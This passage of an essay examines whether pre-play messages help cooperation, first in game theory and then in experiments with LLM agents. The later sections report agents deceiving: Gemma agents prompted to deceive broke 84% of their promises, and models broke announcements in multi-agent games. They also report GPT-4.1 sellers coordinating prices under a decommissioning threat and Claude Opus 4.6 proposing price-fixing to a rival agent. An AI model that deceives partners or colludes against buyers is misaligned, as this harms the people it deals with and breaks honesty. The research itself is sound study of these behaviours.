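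Cooperation can also pass if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after B defects, B must cooperate for one round while A defects, and then both cooperate again. If B refuses, the penalty restarts in the next round. At δ = 0.5, the expected totals are as follows:

- A gets 50 + 40 = 90 by insisting on the penalty and 80 by forgiving B at once, so it has no reason to forgive.
- B gets 12 + 40 = 52 by accepting the penalty. If it defects again and accepts a round later, it gets 25 + 26 = 51, so it accepts.
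- If B had cooperated all along, it would have got 80. Defecting and then paying the penalty gives it 50 + 26 = 76, so it doesn't defect in the first place.

This one-round penalty works when δ is at least 13/28, or about 0.46. When δ is between 0.40 and 0.46, it could not sustain cooperation, but grim trigger could between players who never forgive.

Farrell and Maskin show that in the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation rules out none of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows, provided players are patient enough. In other games it rules out more. For example, it makes very unequal cartels harder to sustain. When two patient sellers choose quantities and share the full monopoly profit, each must receive at least about a ninth of it, or the punishments that keep it from cheating would not survive renegotiation. When they choose prices, each needs almost a third. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors,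 only the payoffs of the single-round equilibrium survive.

In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The one-round penalty doesn't depend on that step, since we can check each player's choice directly.

Kartal and Müller's participants could chat before every round, so they could also have persuaded each other to call off a punishment. Both players cooperated in 70% of first rounds and 66% of all rounds, so the prospect of easy forgiveness evidently didn't ruin cooperation. But the games lasted only two rounds on average, which left little time for punishment or forgiveness.

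### Signals that spread by evolution

Signals can also affect cooperation among players who don't reason about them. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considers a population in which successful strategies become more common and new ones occasionally appear by mutation.

Suppose everyone defects in single-round dilemmas and earns 25 points. A few mutants appear who send a new signal, cooperate with others who send it, and defect against everyone else. Robson calls the signal a "secret handshake". The mutants earn 25 against ordinary defectors, the same as the defectors earn, and 40 with each other. Their average is higher, so they spread.

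Imitators can then exploit players who use the handshake by sending the signal and defecting. If a share *x* of the population uses the handshake sincerely and a share *y* imitates it, an imitator earns 10*x* + 13*y* more points per round than a sincere player. This difference is always positive, so the imitators take over. The signal then no longer distinguishes anyone and payoffs fall back to 25, so cooperation in the single-round dilemma is only temporary.

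Repetition gives the sincere players some protection. Suppose that at δ = 0.5 they play grim trigger with anyone who sends the signal. The expected totals are then the same as those that gave the 72% threshold, so sincere players do better as long as they make up at least 72% of those who send the signal. The first mutants easily meet this condition because nobody else is using their signal yet. A few later imitators can't spread, but a large enough group could.

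Robson suggests that this argument makes the evolution of cooperation in the repeated dilemma "ultimately inevitable". That may be too strong, since the argument depends on a steady supply of signals that defectors don't already send. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, by Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya, shows only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare. Players in their model can send a costly signal before each round, which isn't strictly cheap talk, but the cost may help cooperation return. Once imitators have made a signal worthless, defectors who don't send it do better than those who do, and as the imitators disappear the signal can become useful again.

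## What happens when AI agents talk before they act

In theory, cheap talk can help players select a cooperative equilibrium or reveal which of them are willing to cooperate. To tell these effects apart among AI agents, researchers need to have some agents play without messages and check whether those that send messages do what they said. Few experiments do both. Several also give the agents a character in the prompt, so any cooperation is partly due to the designer.

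### Steadier play

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Nunzio Lorè, Hongan Zhu and Babak Heydari had copies of four small open-weight models play 19,200 ten-round games. In half the games, each agent sent its partner one sentence before every round. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, snowdrift (also called chicken) or harmony, in which cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play. The main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from the round before. Messages cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average.

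An agent can switch less without cooperating more. With the usual payoffs, two agents that always defect never switch, and each earns 25 points a round. If they instead alternate in step, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next, they switch every round and average 32.5 points each. If messages made the alternating pair defect permanently, switching would stop and each agent would earn 7.5 fewer points a round on average.

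The agents in this experiment mostly settled on cooperation. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. The similar increase across games casts doubt on the idea that talk solved the dilemma, because one of the games, harmony, has no dilemma, and self-interested players should cooperate in it without messages.

The behaviour without messages suggests another explanation. The table shows switching in the prisoner's dilemma.

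| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 13% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 22% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52% | 36% |

An agent that chose at random each round would switch at most half the time on average, so Qwen and Granite were following a pattern. Across the four games, 92% of Qwen's silent agents switched in every round. In the harmony game this was plainly a mistake. The models may have tended not to repeat their last answer, though Lorè and colleagues did not test this. Much of the average effect therefore comes from messages disrupting this unusual switching in two models.

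The researchers also replaced the latest message in recorded games and recalculated how likely the model was to choose each action. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message, and unrelated text reduced it by 7. Qwen's own message, presented as its partner's, reduced switching as much as the partner's real one. For Falcon, unrelated text had as much effect as the real message, and for Gemma and Granite the real message had almost no immediate effect.

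These agents' cooperation is endogenous in the sense that nobody told them to cooperate or forced them to. But there is little sign that they used the messages to learn about each other or to select an equilibrium.

### Repairing trust after a mistake

Talk is more clearly useful when players sometimes defect by accident. Suppose two players are both using tit-for-tat and A defects by mistake. B retaliates while A goes back to cooperating, then A retaliates while B cooperates, and so on, so they average 31 points instead of 40. A message explaining the mistake could end this cycle if B believes it.

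Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested communication between copies of the model Gemma-3-12B. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, although every game lasted 30 rounds, and the software had a 10% chance of reversing each chosen action. After choosing, each agent wrote a message that its partner read before the next round. Some agents had neutral instructions to maximise their payoff. Others had instructions to be benevolent and not deceive or exploit anyone, and others had instructions to deceive for their own benefit.

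Messages made the neutral agents more forgiving. After both players defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated again in round 18. In a game without messages between two neutral agents, the agents' retaliation got out of sync, as in the tit-for-tat example, and both defected until the end.

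Neutral agents sent a false promise or a false excuse about 1% of the time and benevolent agents never did, while deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. The deceptive agents gained little from this, because their partners stopped cooperating. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 3, a deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral partner, while a neutral agent averaged 2.33 against another neutral one. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, deceptive agents disappeared when agents could send messages. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the simulations.

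The talk here reveals who is willing to cooperate, and it works because the honest types don't lie. But the prompt created those types, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would stay honest if they were free to choose. Even with messages, the benevolent agents chose to cooperate only 33% of the time, compared with 28% without them.

### When cooperation can't be withheld from one partner

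The same three types then played a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, an agent either harvested apples, which the harvesters shared, or cleaned up pollution and earned nothing. Too much pollution reduced the apple supply. The table shows average points per round when one newcomer joined three agents of another type.

| Newcomer and its partners | Newcomer, silent | Newcomer, messages | Each partner, silent | Each partner, messages |
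|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

Messages nearly doubled a lone deceiver's score and left its partners worse off. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver had pledged to clean. Its partners responded by cleaning more, in 71% to 78% of rounds compared with 62% to 63% without messages. The group's total also rose, from 10.2 to 11.3 points when the partners were benevolent, so communication looks beneficial if only the total is considered.

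In the two-player dilemma, the victim of a lie can respond by defecting. With the usual payoffs, this raises the victim's score from 12 points to 25, cuts the liar's from 50 to 25, and harms no one else.

A cleaner has no such option. Pollution grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. If one of them stops in protest, pollution rises by 4 units a round until everyone's harvest shrinks, and the honest agents lose at least as much as the deceiver. As long as someone keeps cleaning, the deceiver can keep harvesting and making promises.

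The two games also differ in the number of players and in whether messages were private or public, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of withholding. A better test would keep the group of four and let its members exclude one agent from the harvest.

### Announcements that agents plan to break

Agents that are not told to deceive also break their word, and how often depends heavily on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose its real action after seeing all the announcements. The table gives examples of how often agents broke their announcements in groups where all five used the same model.

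| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent has little reason to mislead the others. In the El Farol bar game, the bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the group goes, so an agent that wants to go would like the others to stay home. Shi and colleagues conclude that the same model ranges from 0% to 98.6%, but by their own figures the two extremes come from different models.

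Where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each agent was told to maximise its outcome, asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and told that its final choice was private.

An agent can break its announcement without exploiting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but each earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap one and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each.

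Honesty doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 shared a group in this game, about 90% of their first announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, both models truthfully announced the expensive one. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their payoff stayed at 2 even as their messages became accurate, which is what the theory predicts when defecting is better whatever the others do.

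Llama did badly in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points, compared with 2.37 for each of the others, and among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats an announcement as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. Llama earned less when it spoke last, after hearing the others, which suggests that their announcements influenced it. But Llama agents playing each other ordered the cheap meal even after everyone had announced the expensive one. Llama may therefore lose to the other models mostly because it orders the cheap meal regardless of what anyone announces.

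The gaps were much smaller in the other games. Every group made announcements, so the experiment can't show whether talk raised or lowered cooperation compared with silence.

### People talking to GPT-5.2

The best evidence that talk can select a cooperative equilibrium comes from people paired with an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 participants knowingly play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, while another 54 played each other. Each participant played seven games, with an 80% chance after each round that the game would continue. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

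With these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.35, and a player needs only about 27% confidence in its partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium with little strategic risk before the agents talked.

| Partner and chat | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
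| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | about 77% | 69% |

One conversation before the first round produced almost the whole effect, and it did so by changing how the people played. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about nine games out of ten or more in every version, including the one without chat, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. Without chat, half of the participants' choices were defections against a partner that was willing to cooperate. The chat seems to have persuaded people of that willingness.

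The comparison needs some caution because the participants who could chat with GPT-5.2 were students in Lancaster, while those who played it in silence were in Birmingham, as were the human pairs. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the location to matter because the software and procedures were the same. The size of the effect also makes location an unlikely explanation.

Anwar and Georgalos's experiment closely follows one that Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler ran with pairs of people. According to Anwar and Georgalos, chat before the first round raised cooperation in those pairs by 53 percentage points, and chat before every round raised it further. When people played with GPT-5.2, chatting before every round instead of only the first added less than one point. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 was so reliable that people had nothing left to discuss.

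How accurately players could see each other's actions may matter as much. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants received a signal of their partner's action that was wrong 10% of the time, so honest players sometimes appeared to defect and needed to explain. In the newer experiment, actions were always visible. Gemma's messages after accidental defections also suggest that later conversations are most useful when there are mistakes to explain. The human pairs in the newer experiment could all chat before every round, so we can't tell from it whether one chat would have been enough for people too.

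In the chats between people and GPT-5.2, promises were more reliable than threats. Speakers who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept that promise at least 94% of the time when the partner cooperated. Speakers who threatened to punish defection did so in only half of the 108 cases in which the partner defected. People can apparently sustain cooperation with threats they don't always mean, as long as the threats are seldom tested.

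### Words, numbers and noise

If agents cooperate because of what their messages mean, meaningless messages should have no effect. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language with silence, ten-number sequences chosen by the agents, and random numbers from outside. Pairs of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played the four types of game from Lorè and colleagues' experiment. The prompt made each agent either cooperative or selfish.

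The effect of each type of message varied by model. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging words made selfish GPT-4o agents cooperate more. Selfish Claude agents cooperated 2% of the time after exchanging words, but 53% after exchanging decimal numbers. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 33% of the time with words and more than 54% with any kind of number. Random numbers reduced cooperation between two cooperative Mistral agents to about 60%, from at least 85% under the other conditions.

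The agents' own numbers had some influence. In single-round games where an agent could read its partner's numbers, its action was significantly related to them in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and character. Random numbers from outside were not significantly related to the action in any of 53 combinations. But numbers that agents had produced without being told to communicate were related to the reader's action about as often, in 23 of 57 combinations. The agents often picked numbers from the payoff table, such as 5 in harmony, so readers may have been reacting to a reminder of the payoffs rather than to a deliberate signal.

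A single-round dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium for messages to help select, so the models in these results seem to be responding to whether there is a message and what form it takes. These responses differ between companies' models.

### Learning to talk from nothing

Unlike LLMs, which start with a shared language, reinforcement learners usually start with symbols that mean nothing, so any meaning has to come from their rewards. This makes them a cleaner test of whether incentives alone can make talk useful.

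In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), pairs of agents learned to divide a set of goods. They could exchange non-binding messages and make binding proposals. Agents that received only their own reward learned to negotiate fairly through the proposals but did not learn to use the messages effectively. Agents that received the sum of both rewards did. A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), reports that self-interested learners similarly fail to use non-binding messages effectively in dilemmas that unfold over many steps.

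The likely cause is that defectors gain by copying any symbol that cooperators use, so partners learn to ignore it. Robson's secret handshake failed for the same reason.

Some researchers have avoided this by giving learners an extra reward for messages that change what others do. Others have written the messages in advance. In work by Jacob Crandall and colleagues that Anwar and Georgalos cite, pre-programmed phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines. The designer supplies the reason to talk in the first approach and the meaning of the words in the second, so the cooperation comes less from the agents themselves than it appears to.

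Learners with the same interests do better. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that an informative language emerges when a sender learns by trial and error and a receiver with the same goals learns faster. The language is usually incomplete, with some different situations sharing a message, because the experimentation needed for learning interferes. The paper also cites simulations by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan in which both sides learn and their messages convey a good deal of information. Talk benefits both sides here, but it did not have to overcome any conflict between them.

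### Sellers that exchange messages

When talking helps sellers, it does so at the buyers' expense. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The sellers could message each other once per round in ten sessions, but not in ten others. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude.

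| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |

Sellers that could talk planned more coordination, asked for higher prices and set prices closer to each other's. They also seem to have earned less, presumably because buyers refused many of their offers, but the 95% intervals for profit overlap widely, so this difference is uncertain. If the averages are right, talk hurt the buyers without helping the sellers, at least over 30 rounds. Towards the end, though, the sellers with messages turned more of their high prices into profit.

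Instructions mattered more than the message channel. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was reading the sellers' messages lowered it to $86.24, but with both the threat and the warning it was $96.16.

Agents also propose collusion in more open-ended settings. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water to protect everyone's margins.

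Another model checked the emails against the simulator's records and classified 12.6% as misaligned. Most of these contained false factual claims, and only a minority proposed fixing prices. Agents that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Cheap talk between competitors was therefore mostly honest and seldom an attempt to fix prices. Li and colleagues counted a proposal whether or not anyone acted on it, so these figures don't show how often talk raised prices.

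A price agreement also needs someone to punish sellers that break it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy, and comparing its rival's prices in the two versions. A rival that cares only about current profit would respond to a 10% cut with a cut roughly 40% as large. Of nine prompted models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 clearly responded more strongly, matching the whole cut. When its instructions said that only the current period counted, its cut was also about 40% as large.

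The sellers in these tests wrote notes to themselves rather than messages to each other. Most models that wrote about price wars never started one, even though their notes were private. So talk of punishment is weak evidence that an agreement between AI sellers would hold, and a lack of such talk may be equally uninformative.

### Habits learned from human text

LLM agents may keep promises because they learned from human text, in which people who promise something usually do it. On this view, an agent that has written "I will cooperate" then cooperates because such text usually continues that way, and the game's incentives would have little effect.

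Several results fit this explanation. Gemma agents with neutral instructions almost never made a false promise, although an agent maximising its payoff would sometimes gain from one. Messages raised cooperation by similar amounts in four games with very different incentives. Self-interested reinforcement learners, which have never read human text, don't use messages that have no direct effect on payoffs.

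Other results are harder to fit with this explanation. GPT-5.2, which cooperated dependably with people, broke nearly all its announcements in the diner's dilemma. Selfish Claude and DeepSeek agents cooperated less when they exchanged words than when they exchanged numbers, although a habit of keeping promises should have made them cooperate more when they used words. People also break promises, as most of Charness's students did in the single-round dilemma, so a model that had learned human habits in detail might keep its word in friendly settings and break it in competitive ones. But that would explain almost any result, so it is difficult to test with the existing experiments.

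The two explanations make different predictions about the continuation probability, δ. If incentives explain the effect, promises should matter only when δ is between 0.4 and about 0.61, the range already worked out for players who start at even odds. A learned habit of keeping and believing promises should raise cooperation at δ = 0.3 as well. None of the experiments with messages varied δ, so running the same model with and without messages at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 could help distinguish the explanations.

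Habit and incentive can also work together. The theory doesn't explain where the expectation that promises will be taken seriously comes from, but for LLMs, human text is a plausible source. GPT-5.2's partners needed to know that it kept its promises, but not why.

Whether an agent cooperates because of an incentive or out of habit matters more when someone can change the agent. An incentive remains as long as the payoffs and the chance of another round stay the same, but a few words of instruction can override a habit. Gemma's rate of false promises was about 1% with neutral instructions and 84% when it was told to deceive, and its partners could not see which instructions it had received.
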